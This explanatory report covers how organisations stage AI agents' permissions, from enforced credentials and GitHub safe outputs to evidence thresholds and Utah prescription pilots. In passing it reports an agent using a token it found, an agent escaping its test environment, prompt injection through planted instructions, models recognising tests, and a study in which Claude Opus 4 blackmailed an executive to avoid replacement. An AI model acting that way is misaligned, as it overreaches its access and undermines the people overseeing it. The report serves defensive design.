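A program outside the model enforces permissions, so they don't depend on how the model reads an instruction. If an office only tells its invoice agent never to pay anything without asking, the model may misread that instruction or follow a planted one instead. The software may also drop the instruction from a long session, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox.

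Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes limits that users state in conversation and limits that they write in the settings. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload code to the shared server, the model that checks actions in auto mode treats this as a reason to block uploads. But that model rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost when the software compresses the conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule to the settings, which blocks the action in every mode. Asking Claude to change its own mode has no effect, so users can't loosen the settings through chat.

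An organisation can enforce a permission in four places.

| Where the rule applies | A rule for the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The credential | Its login to the accounts system can view records but not change them | The agent finds another login |
| The list of tools | It has "open invoice" and "open order" but no "pay invoice" | A general tool, such as one that runs commands, does the same job |
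| The connected application | The bank refuses any payment without a clerk's signature | The clerk signs without reading |
| The network | Its computer can reach only the accounts system and the model's provider | Data leaves through an allowed address |

The most important control is usually the agent's credential. If its login can't make payments, the bank refuses a payment request whether it comes from an approved tool, a script the agent wrote or an instruction hidden in an invoice. Removing the "pay invoice" tool is quicker but blocks only one of these routes. Rules in the connected application also apply to people and other programs. On GitHub, for example, a project can block unreviewed changes to its main branch, even when Claude Code's own rules would let the agent upload code there.

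### GitHub Agentic Workflows, step by step

GitHub Actions runs programs automatically when something happens in a code project, such as someone filing a bug report. The programs in one run normally share a machine and can see the same passwords and keys. That suits scripts that do the same thing every time, but an agent may do something unexpected. GitHub therefore designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse whatever channels it has.

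The developer who writes a workflow sets the agent's permissions at the top of the file. This example, for a workflow that answers bug reports, combines options from GitHub's documentation:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]       # start when someone opens an issue
permissions:
  contents: read          # the agent may read the code
  issues: read            # and the issues, but change neither
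network:
  allowed:
    - defaults            # it can reach only basic infrastructure
safe-outputs:
  staged: true            # preview only; delete this line to go live
  add-comment:
    max: 1                # it may propose one comment
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1                # and one change to the code
```

The entries under `safe-outputs` list what the agent may propose. GitHub gives a separate job, not the agent, the write permission needed to carry out a proposal. Before anything runs, a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. In strict mode, the compiler rejects the file if it asks for write permission for the agent or uses a wildcard in its list of web addresses.

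Suppose the developers have deleted the `staged` line, and a maintainer opens an issue quoting a customer's complaint that the invoice reader crashes on dates written with dots. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and the more formal *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describe what happens next.

1. The software checks that the maintainer's role allows them to start the workflow. It then cleans the text of the issue, for example by removing web addresses that aren't on an approved list.
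2. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, and reads the issue and the code. It has no keys of its own. One outside program adds the key for the model's provider to each request, another holds the GitHub credential, and a firewall limits the addresses the agent can reach.
3. The agent finds the faulty line of code and calls a tool named `add_comment` with its reply. The tool checks that the request has the right format and adds it to a file, but posts nothing.
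4. The agent finishes, and the software stores the file where later jobs can download it.
5. A detection job, which runs apart from the agent and has no write permission, asks an AI model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
6. If the file passes, another job downloads it, cleans the text again, enforces the limit of one comment and posts the reply. This job may write to issues but can't change the code.

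A proposed code change takes the same route. The agent edits a copy of the code, and the software saves the differences for the later jobs. The job that opens the pull request needs permission to write code, which the comment job doesn't have. A maintainer then decides whether to merge the change.

No person decides whether the comment is posted. GitHub summarises the sequence as "Read. Propose. Check. Apply." and states that the agent doesn't have the authority to change the project. That is true of the agent's credentials. Under the stricter test for action rights, though, a request that leads to a public comment without a person's decision is an action, however many programs handle it. A team that wants only suggestions can leave the workflow in staged mode, which previews every output without writing anything.

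A fixed program can count comments, remove web addresses and reject any type of change the developers didn't list, and it will do so every time. But it can't determine whether a comment is true or whether its reader should see what it contains. GitHub's specification notes that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits, and GitLost leaked a private file through a comment that the workflow allowed.

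The detection job is meant to fill some of that gap. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model answers three yes-or-no questions, and the workflow stops if any answer is "yes" or if the detection job itself fails. By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two may overlook the same things. A developer can switch detection off with one line or add other scanners.

One of GitHub's examples shows why a team should test such a check with bad input. It adds a scanner called Llama Guard and passes the agent's output if the scanner's answer contains the word "safe". The word "unsafe" also contains "safe", so the example would let through output that the scanner flagged.

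An invoice office could copy the design without using GitHub. The agent writes "pay invoice 4471, 312 euros" to a file. An ordinary program confirms that the amount matches the order, that the supplier's bank account hasn't changed and that the day's total is below a limit. During the suggestion period, a clerk reads the file and makes the payment. If the company later lets the agent pay, it adds a program that holds the bank login and makes the payments. The company can withdraw that permission by switching the program off. The agent uses the same tools before and after it gets permission to pay, so its record of suggestions stays relevant.

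### The modes of Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent on a developer's own computer can't easily work this way, because the developer wants to see edits and test results as they happen. The makers of these agents offer modes instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex combines two controls. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

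| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| To approve most changes | In Manual mode, the agent reads freely and asks before most edits, commands and network requests | In the `read-only` sandbox, the agent reads freely and asks before edits, commands and network access |
| To see a plan first | In Plan mode, the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan | OpenAI recommends the `read-only` sandbox for planning too |
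| To let the agent edit the project | In accept-edits mode, the agent edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder | In the `workspace-write` sandbox, the agent edits files and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before leaving it or using the network |
| To have a model review requests | In auto mode, a second model checks most commands and network requests | With auto-review, a second model checks only requests that already need approval, such as one to leave the sandbox |
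| To have no interruptions | In `dontAsk` mode, the software refuses anything that would need a prompt | With the policy `never`, the agent works inside the sandbox and can't ask to leave it |
| To remove the limits | `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all checks | `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox |

The two products protect the user differently, though they look similar in the table. Claude Code's modes mainly determine whether the agent asks before acting. The user can also switch on a separate sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. Codex applies its sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the boundary also covers programs that the agent starts, such as Git, which records the history of a project's files. If a Codex user approves nothing, the agent can still damage files in the workspace, but its commands can't change files elsewhere.

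OpenAI has since brought these controls to the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's partly Chinese permissions page, *权限*, lists three choices: asking the user, automatic review and full access. Switching from asking the user to automatic review changes who answers a request to cross the boundary, but the boundary stays the same.

Plan mode is the closest of these to "read, compile and suggest", but it doesn't always limit the agent to reading. When auto mode is available, the agent may run commands during planning if the checking model approves them. If the user has made `bypassPermissions` available in the session, Anthropic says Claude is still instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The screen shows the same mode whether the software blocks edits or Claude has only been instructed not to make them.

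Approving a plan also gives the agent permissions beyond the plan itself. The user chooses whether to approve each later edit by hand or let the agent continue in auto mode, and that choice applies to the whole session, including steps the plan never mentioned. If the user started the session with permissions bypassed, approving the plan turns off further prompts. In the invoice office, approving a plan to match March invoices would then let the agent do anything with the accounts until the evening.

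These modes provide gating but not staging by themselves, because a developer can switch from planning to editing with a keystroke. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permissions bypassed. An organisation that wants to stage an agent's rights therefore has to take the choice away from individual users. Administrators can disable the bypass mode in Claude Code. OpenAI says its own staff can run Codex only in the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes, and need approval before it contacts an unfamiliar web address.

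### Drafts, branches, dry runs and undo

An office can also set up an action so that a person sees it before it takes effect. The simplest way is to have the agent produce a draft that is complete except for the last step. The invoice agent might prepare a batch of payments in the bank's system and leave it for a clerk to sign. This works only if the agent's login can't sign the batch and nobody mistakes the batch for one that a colleague has already checked.

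A branch is a separate version of a project's files. The agent can change 30 files on a branch, and a reviewer can see every difference from the main version at once. This is more informative than 30 separate prompts, because an edit that looks odd alone may make sense beside the others. The office could do the same with its supplier list by letting the agent correct addresses in a copy and showing the clerk the old and new versions side by side. If someone edits the original in the meantime, the office has to compare the two again before replacing anything, or it will lose that person's work.

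In a dry run, a program does everything except make the final change, and lists what it would have done. A clerk who previews a batch of payments and sees "143 payments, 122,400 euros" may notice that the total is twice the usual amount, which no single invoice would show. GitHub's staged mode is a dry run for a whole workflow. A dry run's list is reliable only if the program takes the same steps in the preview and the real run, and the data may change between the two. A payment program can guard against changed data by saving the exact list the clerk approved and making no payments if anything in it has changed.

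With undo, a person sees the result only after the change, so an office needs a saved copy of the earlier state, a way to protect that copy from the agent, and someone who notices the mistake in time. OpenAI's Codex takes the first two into account. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit a folder if a version control program such as Git keeps its history, and recommends read-only access otherwise. Even when the agent can edit a project, the sandbox keeps the folder containing Git's history read-only, so an agent that damages the files can't also erase the record needed to restore them. But the history contains only what someone has saved to it, so a developer who last saved to it at lunch could lose the afternoon's work.

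The office can't recall an email after the supplier has read it, but it can hold each payment for a few hours to leave time to undo mistakes, much as Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours. The clerk should receive a list of the waiting payments, because the delay helps only if someone checks them before it ends.

### Setting permissions for a whole workflow

An office can sort an agent's actions into five classes and set a separate autonomy level for each. Reading covers searches and queries. Writing covers changes that the agent can reverse in the same system without a saved copy. Sending covers messages to people outside the team, and spending covers money and other resources. Deleting covers anything that a person could recover only from a backup or by rebuilding it, if at all.

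The levels resemble those for self-driving cars:

- Level 0, manual: a person does all the work.
- Level 1, advisory: the agent recommends or drafts, and a person performs every action.
- Level 2, supervised: the agent acts after a person approves each action.
- Level 3, conditional: the agent acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- Level 4, independent: the agent acts, and a person audits the results afterwards.

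The line between suggesting and acting falls between levels 1 and 2. For its first months, the invoice agent might have these permissions:

| Class | The agent's action | Level | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open an invoice, its order and the supplier's record | 4 | A login that can view only those records |
| Write | Mark an invoice "under review" | 3, for at most 50 invoices a day | A role in the accounts system that can change only this mark, and a program that counts |
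| Send | Email a supplier about a mismatch | 1 | A tool that only saves drafts |
| Spend | Pay an invoice | 1 | No bank login |
| Delete | Remove a duplicate record | 0 | A role in the accounts system that can't delete |

This follows the weak form of the ordering. Under the strong form, the second row would also start at level 1. If the company later grants payment rights, it could move spending to level 2, where a clerk approves every payment, and then to level 3 for invoices under 500 euros. Because the agent reads text from strangers, it should stay at level 2 or below for sending, spending and deleting unless the office adds tighter limits.

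Some actions are hard to classify. Changing a supplier's bank details looks like writing if the accounts system keeps the old number, but it is closer to deleting if the new number replaces the only copy. Restoring the old number doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong account, so the office should probably treat this change as strictly as a payment. Even an agent with no access to the bank can spend money, because each request to the model costs something. By default, GitHub stops a workflow's run at 1,000 credits, worth 10 dollars, and limits each workflow to 50 dollars a day.

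The last column matters most, because a level in the table doesn't restrict the agent until software enforces it. The email row shows how to do this for a product like Gmail, where one permission covers both drafting and sending. The office can give the Gmail login to its own small program and let the agent call only that program's "save draft" function. Each row should also list the person responsible for it and an expiry date.

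### Where software limits fail

The limit in the "read" row is hard to enforce if the agent can use a shell, the text interface through which it runs other programs. The same program can often both read and change things. Git, for example, can list a project's history or erase part of it, depending on the words that follow its name. Claude Code keeps a list of commands that only read. In its `untrusted` setting, Codex runs only read commands known to be safe without approval, and it asks before using Git options that write to a file or override settings.

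Users often undo these precautions by allowing broad exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% with rules for programs such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. Python will run any script the agent writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Claude Code ignores these broad rules in auto mode but applies them again when the user leaves that mode.

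A sandbox works better, because the operating system blocks a forbidden write no matter which program attempts it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a more detailed version, still in beta, in which an administrator marks each folder or type of file as readable, writable or off limits. An agent can then edit a project without seeing the files that usually hold its passwords. Writing the rules takes some care, because a rule for a specific folder overrides a broader one. If an administrator blocks "Documents" and later opens a folder inside it, the agent can access that folder.

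These rules cover commands on the user's own computer. When an agent uses a connected service, the change happens on somebody else's server, where the local sandbox has no effect. Codex always asks for approval if the service labels a tool destructive, but such labels are only hints.

Broad credentials can also let an agent make changes it was only meant to propose. Suppose the office removes the "pay invoice" tool but leaves the bank login in a settings file. An agent with a shell can read the file, write a short script and log in, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found. A workflow on GitHub can also hold a permission called `id-token: write`, which lets it request a short-lived login to a cloud provider such as Amazon. GitHub doesn't require safe outputs for this, because the permission doesn't let the workflow change anything in the code project. The settings at the cloud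 provider determine what the login can change there, so a workflow that is read-only on GitHub might still be able to alter a live system.

All these permissions also depend on the environment that enforces them. GitHub's design relies on the machine, the container software and the firewall, and GitHub warns that its other guarantees may not hold if this layer fails. The agent behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, had escaped its test environment.

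An office can test part of its environment before relying on it. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside the sandbox, so an administrator can try to write to a forbidden folder and see whether the attempt fails. The office can also keep the bank login on a separate machine that the agent's machine can't contact. An agent that escaped its container would then have to break into a second system before it could pay anyone.

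## What evidence should an agent show before it may act?

An agent should have a record of making few enough mistakes on the same kind of task, and someone should have checked that record against what turned out to be right. The number of cases needed depends on how much damage a mistake can do. A few dozen may be enough for small payments, but no realistic number is enough for very large ones. The record is much weaker evidence once the model or the work changes, so permission to act should have an end date and a rule for withdrawing it.

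### Shadow running

In shadow running, an agent makes decisions about live work and the software records them without carrying them out. The invoice clerk works as before without seeing the agent's answers, and the office later compares the two sets of answers. This tests the agent more fairly than a suggestion period, in which the clerk sees the agent's answer first and may repeat its mistakes. But shadow running saves the clerk no time, so an office might shadow the agent for a few weeks, then show the clerk its suggestions for all but a random sample of invoices.

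GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for Agentic Workflows, describes four steps in which a workflow first only reports, then previews its changes in staged mode, then makes real changes to a disposable target, and finally writes to the live project. GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation", but unlike in shadow running, the agent carries out its decisions. Staged mode is usually enough if the main worry is the agent's judgement. The disposable target helps when the change itself might go wrong, for example if two simultaneous runs both do the same job. The invoice office could use its bank's test system to see what happens when the agent sends the same batch of payments twice.

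GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs. For the invoice agent, that means saving the answer with the date, the model version and the records the agent had opened. Without them, someone checking in June might blame the agent for ignoring a credit note that arrived after its decision in March.

The right length for a trial depends on the work. tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, suggests that a trial may need only days for common requests but weeks for rare types of transaction, because the agent has to perform acceptably on every meaningful part of the workload. It also recommends setting the criteria for leaving shadow mode before the trial begins. A manager who sets them afterwards can easily choose a threshold that the agent has already met.

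### Scoring outcomes instead of approvals

Because people often approve carelessly, the office should score the agent on what happened later.

| Agent's answer | Clerk's decision | What happened later | Score for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Paid | The supplier returned a duplicate payment | Wrong, despite the approval |
| Pay | Held | The warehouse confirmed a full delivery | Right, despite the refusal |
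| Hold | Paid | An audit found nothing wrong | Too cautious |
| Pay | Paid | Nobody complained | Unknown until someone checks |

Most invoices will fall in the last row. A supplier who is paid twice may keep quiet, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence. The office still needs a blind check of a random sample. It also has to wait for results, so if suppliers usually take up to 60 days to report a problem, it can't count the last two months of invoices yet.

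Later corrections can be wrong too. GitHub recommends recording whether a person or a program made each correction and whether that source is trustworthy. Otherwise a faulty program could add wrong corrections to the ledger and make a good agent look bad.

### The thresholds for software deployment agents

Few proposals specify exactly how good an agent's record must be. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) does so for agents that help release software. Such an agent might study failed tests, watch how a new version performs for a small share of users, and withdraw it if errors rise. The table lists the requirement for each promotion and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate when an agent only just meets it.

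| Promotion | Requirement | Bare pass | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% |
| From acting with approval to acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| From narrow limits to full autonomy with a kill switch and continuous audit | 95% success over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
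| The same promotion | No policy violation over 100 deployments | 0 of 100 | Up to 3% |

Baqar and colleagues did not test these thresholds. In their case study, the agents spent two weeks recommending, two weeks acting with approval and four weeks acting alone within narrow limits. The agents never reached the last tier, and the paper doesn't report how many decisions they had made before each promotion, or how many of those were right.

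The results are also unreliable. Baqar and colleagues call them "anonymized/simulated", and the figures in their text differ from those in their table. The time to release a change fell from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in the table but from 5.2 to 3.4 in the text. The table lists one blocked policy violation, while the text lists none. The agents' decisions matched expert judgement in 85.2% of cases according to the table and 87.5% according to the text. Both figures are well below the 95% success rate required for the last promotion, so the study provides no evidence that an agent can meet the thresholds or that an agent that meets them is safe.

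Small samples make the first threshold particularly weak. An agent that is right only 75% of the time has about a 10% chance of scoring 26 or more out of 30. If the company lets it try again with a new batch each time it fails, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 64%. A good agent that is right 90% of the time still has about an 18% chance of scoring below 26 and failing. A larger batch reduces both errors, but the company has to fix its size in advance and count every attempt.

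The second threshold has a different weakness. It measures agreement with people's approvals, so a careless approver makes the agent look better.

Only the third mentions serious violations separately, which is sensible because an agent can commit them and still have a high average. But an agent that breaks a policy an average of once per 100 deployments has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation.

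### The rule of three

If an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, its chance of handling *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* cases without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

An agent needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases. The invoice agent can collect these in 15 working days, but an agent that makes five deployments a week would need over 11 years. A rule such as "three months without an incident" therefore sets very different standards for the two agents. The deployment agent would make about 65 deployments in that time, and 65 without an incident would rule out only error rates above about 5%.

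One serious error doesn't have to end the trial, but the agent then needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. With two, it needs about 6,300. The number also depends on how many errors the office detects. If the office detects only 60% of serious errors, the agent needs 5,000 cases with no recorded serious error, because 3,000 would rule out only rates above about 1 in 600.

The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose 40 of the 3,000 clean invoices were in a foreign currency. From those 40, the office can rule out only error rates above about 7% for foreign invoices, so it could reasonably let the agent pay domestic suppliers but not foreign ones.

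The required rate should depend on the cost of a mistake. By the earlier formula, letting the agent act alone is cheaper than review when its error rate is below *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* is the catch rate and *L* is the loss from a mistake. The table uses the earlier invented figures of a 2-euro review and a 60% catch rate.

| Loss from a wrong payment | Error rate below which acting alone is cheaper | Clean cases needed to show it |
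|---|---|---|
| €50 | 6.7% | 45 |
| €500 | 0.67% | 450 |
| €80,000 | 0.004% | 72,000 |

An 85% threshold is too low even for the 50-euro invoices, because it allows a 15% error rate. For the 80,000-euro invoices, the agent would need 360 working days of clean results even if all 200 of its daily invoices were that large. The office should leave those payments with a clerk or find a way to reduce the loss. If a delay before payments become final let the office recover 90% of the money, the requirement would fall to 7,200 clean cases.

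### Two prescription trials in Utah

Utah is testing staged promotion in medicine, with the state deciding when an AI system has earned more freedom. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions that clinicians had written. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, licensed clinicians review every renewal afterwards.

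TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. If the AI had been acting alone, it would have granted about one in 15 of all requests without information that the physician wanted.

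These figures measure agreement with physicians, not whether patients were harmed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only nine cases in ten, a company can't expect an AI to match either of them more often. But two people who agree can both be wrong, so outcomes still matter.

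The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. That is encouraging, but even 250 patients without a serious incident would rule out only serious-incident rates above about 1.2%.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to move to the second, in which the patient may already have the medicine when a physician reviews the decision.

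A newer trial, of Nolla Health's app for prescribing acne creams and gels, has a published rule for advancing to the next phase. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's decision in at least 95% of cases. The app must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases where it should refer an unsuitable patient to a physician. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check a sample of at least 10% each month.

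Separating hard stops from general agreement makes sense because missing a hard stop is more serious than choosing a different cream. But only patients who need a hard stop can show whether the app misses them. If 10 of the first 100 patients need one and the app catches all 10, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of such patients. Regulators could get better evidence by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should all be refused. Sampling in the final phase is weak protection against rare errors. If the app makes five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them.

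### From suggesting to acting

Even a long and accurate record of suggestions may not predict how an agent will act. During a suggestion period, the clerk corrects the accounts each day, so the agent always starts from accurate ones. Once it acts, it has to work from the results of its own earlier steps. It might record a partial delivery as complete in March, then read that entry in April and pay for goods that never arrived. If each step is right 99% of the time and every step depends on the ones before, a 20-step task comes out right only about 82% of the time. GitHub's disposable target helps because the agent can run for weeks in a copy of the accounts, where its mistakes carry over into its later work.

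People may also change their behaviour once the agent can pay. If suppliers learn that it pays matching invoices under 500 euros without a clerk checking them, a dishonest one may split a false bill into several small ones. Nobody has a reason to try this during the shadow period, so a daily limit for each supplier would help more than a longer trial.

A company has to create obstacles to learn how an agent handles them. Baqar and colleagues propose replaying at least 100 past incidents and deliberately causing failures in up to 15% of cases. The invoice office could do the same in its test system with rejected logins, missing orders and a bank that stops responding halfway through a batch. Failures like these would have tested the PocketOS agent better than more routine work.

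A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as the six cyber security agencies warned in 2026. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models recognised tests more easily in agent transcripts than in chat transcripts.

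Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) links this suspicion to behaviour. In a fictional scenario where Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so something else in the model's reasoning may explain part of the gap. Both studies also used models now more than a year old.

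An invoice agent probably won't compare quantities more carefully because it suspects a test. The risk is greater for rare, deliberate misbehaviour, which a short trial is also least likely to reveal. The office can make the trial harder to recognise by having the payment tool return the real tool's "payment queued" message instead of an error that mentions a trial. It should also keep checking a sample of the agent's work after promotion. If the agent makes noticeably more mistakes in live work than in the trial, the trial was a poor guide, whatever the reason.

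### Rules for promotion

GitLab, which makes a platform for building software, advises companies to write down what success rate would justify more autonomy and how many cases it should cover, but it doesn't set either number. It suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output and how often the agent hands work back. It also warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none. That is a reason not to rely on the acceptance rate, since people may accept output without checking it.

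GitLab's most distinctive advice is that once an agent meets the threshold, reviewers should regularly ask why its autonomy *hasn't* widened. This is sensible for marking invoices "under review", where too much caution wastes the clerk's time for little benefit, but less suitable for large payments, where there may never be enough evidence.

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) describe a clinical system that takes on more responsibility in stages. It first only monitors and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a limited direct part in clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. They reject the idea that more autonomy naturally follows from good performance, and their last stage stops short of full autonomy. They also propose measuring the system as a laboratory calibrates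 an instrument, with regular retests on reference cases.

One of Zabolotnii and colleagues' measures is calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If an office's invoice agent reports 99% confidence in each of 1,000 invoices but gets 60 wrong, the office shouldn't use that confidence to decide which invoices skip review. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe their measures as conceptual and set no thresholds, so a hospital would still have to work out how much evidence each level requires.

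GitLab and the clinical model both focus on gaining autonomy. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which Lenny Zeltser summarises for SANS, a cyber security training organisation, gives equal weight to losing it. The five classes of action and five autonomy levels in the invoice agent's permission table come from this matrix. Under this scheme, an agent earns autonomy through its record, can lose it, and holds it only until a set date. For an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes, Zeltser suggests withdrawing autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter.

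A fixed count is easy to apply but ignores volume. If the agent removes 1,000 messages a quarter and averages one mistake per 1,000 removals, it has about a 26% chance of removing two or more legitimate messages in a quarter. That may be acceptable, because an unnecessary demotion only means a person approves removals for a while. Demotion can therefore require much less evidence than promotion.

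The invoice office can set a threshold for withdrawing the agent's payment rights that allows for chance. Suppose the agent now pays invoices alone with a 0.3% error rate, and a second person checks 20 of its 200 invoices each day, or 400 a month. If the office withdraws payment rights after four mistakes in a month's sample, the agent has about a 3% chance of losing them even though its error rate hasn't risen. If the error rate rises to 2%, the office has about a 96% chance of catching the change within a month. By then the agent may have made about 80 mistakes, so the office still needs payment limits.

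AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes software that samples an agent's live work and automatically restores an earlier version of the agent when results cross a threshold. This works if a new version caused the problem. If the suppliers have changed their invoices, the old version may fail too, so the office should return the work to a clerk.

The office could then set these rules for each kind of action, with numbers that suit its own losses:

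| Action | Evidence for promotion | What ends the permission early | Latest renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a new type of record | The task requires it, and tests with fictitious records find no leak | The agent opens a record unrelated to its task | 6 months |
| Mark invoices "under review" | 45 clean cases, and no other program acts on the mark | Four wrong marks in a month's sample | 12 months |
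| Email suppliers without review | 300 drafts with no false statement or private data, and tight limits on what an email may contain | One disclosure of private data | 6 months |
| Pay matching invoices under €500 to known accounts | 450 clean cases checked blind, and no attempt to get around a failed login | One payment to a changed account, or four mistakes in a month's sample | 6 months |
| Pay larger invoices | None is enough, so a clerk approves each payment | One payment without approval | 6 months |
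| Remove duplicate records | 450 clean cases, and a folder from which staff can restore them | One record that staff can't restore | 6 months |

### Renewal after a model change

A new model should also end the permission early, because the agent earned that permission with the old model. Zeltser treats a significant change of model or version as grounds for reopening the decision. TechTarget cites a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that vendors may significantly change a tool after a customer adopts it without the same scrutiny being repeated. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can matter just as much.

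The office doesn't have to repeat the whole trial for each new model. If it has saved 3,000 past invoices with their correct answers and the records as they stood at the time, it can run the new model on all of them in a day. If the old and new models give different answers on 40 invoices, staff can check those 40 to see whether the new model's mistakes are more serious, even if it makes fewer of them. The new model should then shadow live work for a few days, because old invoices won't include the latest suppliers or tricks. It should also repeat the failed-login tests, in case it responds to obstacles differently.

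This only works if the office knows when the model has changed. It should ask the provider for a fixed version and record the version number with every decision. The program that holds the bank login can enforce the rule by blocking payments if the version is unfamiliar or the renewal date has passed. If everyone forgets to review the agent, its payments stop and a clerk takes over.

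## What does the staging cost in speed, and when is another order better?

Requiring an agent to suggest before it may act slows the work down, takes up reviewers' time and keeps the agent from doing work it could do with more rights. An office with 200 invoices a day can probably manage this. As the volume grows, reviewers run out of time, and people start approving without reading or switch the prompts off. If mistakes are easy to undo or a fixed limit caps the damage, it can be better to let an agent take some actions from the first day. The same can be true in cyber defence, where waiting for a person can do more harm than a wrong action.

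### Three separate costs

Review time is the easiest delay to calculate, and a faster agent doesn't reduce it. If a clerk needs two minutes to review each invoice, 200 invoices a day take 6 hours 40 minutes. At 1,000 invoices a day, review takes more than 33 hours, so the office needs five clerks.

Waiting becomes a problem before the clerk's day is full. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that invoices arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others, gives an average wait of

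*wait* = *t* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where *t* is the time per review and *u* is the share of the clerk's day that reviews take up. In an eight-hour day with 200 invoices, *u* is 83% and an invoice waits 10 minutes on average before the clerk opens it. With 230 invoices, *u* is 96% and the average wait is 46 minutes. At 240 invoices the clerk has no slack left, and the backlog keeps growing.

A ten-minute wait for approval hardly matters to a supplier who expects payment within 30 days. It matters more if each step depends on approval of the one before, because an agent that needs 12 approvals in a row would wait two hours. It matters most at night, when the person who gives approval is away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three of its customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked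 until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If it had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first prompt until the engineer came back.

The remaining cost is the benefits the company misses while the agent stays at a low stage. At the earlier price of 2 euros each, reviews cost the invoice office about 8,000 euros a month. The office should count that sum only as the clerk's time, and not again as a missed saving. The missed benefits are whatever else letting the agent make payments would bring, such as paying an invoice on a Sunday to catch a discount.

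Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used its models up to early 2026, argues that these forgone benefits are significant. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better model could explain both changes, though, so they don't show that granting autonomy earlier would have produced better work.

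### When the work outruns the reviewers

Software companies have already run short of review capacity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company roughly reached that target after ten months, but review didn't keep up.

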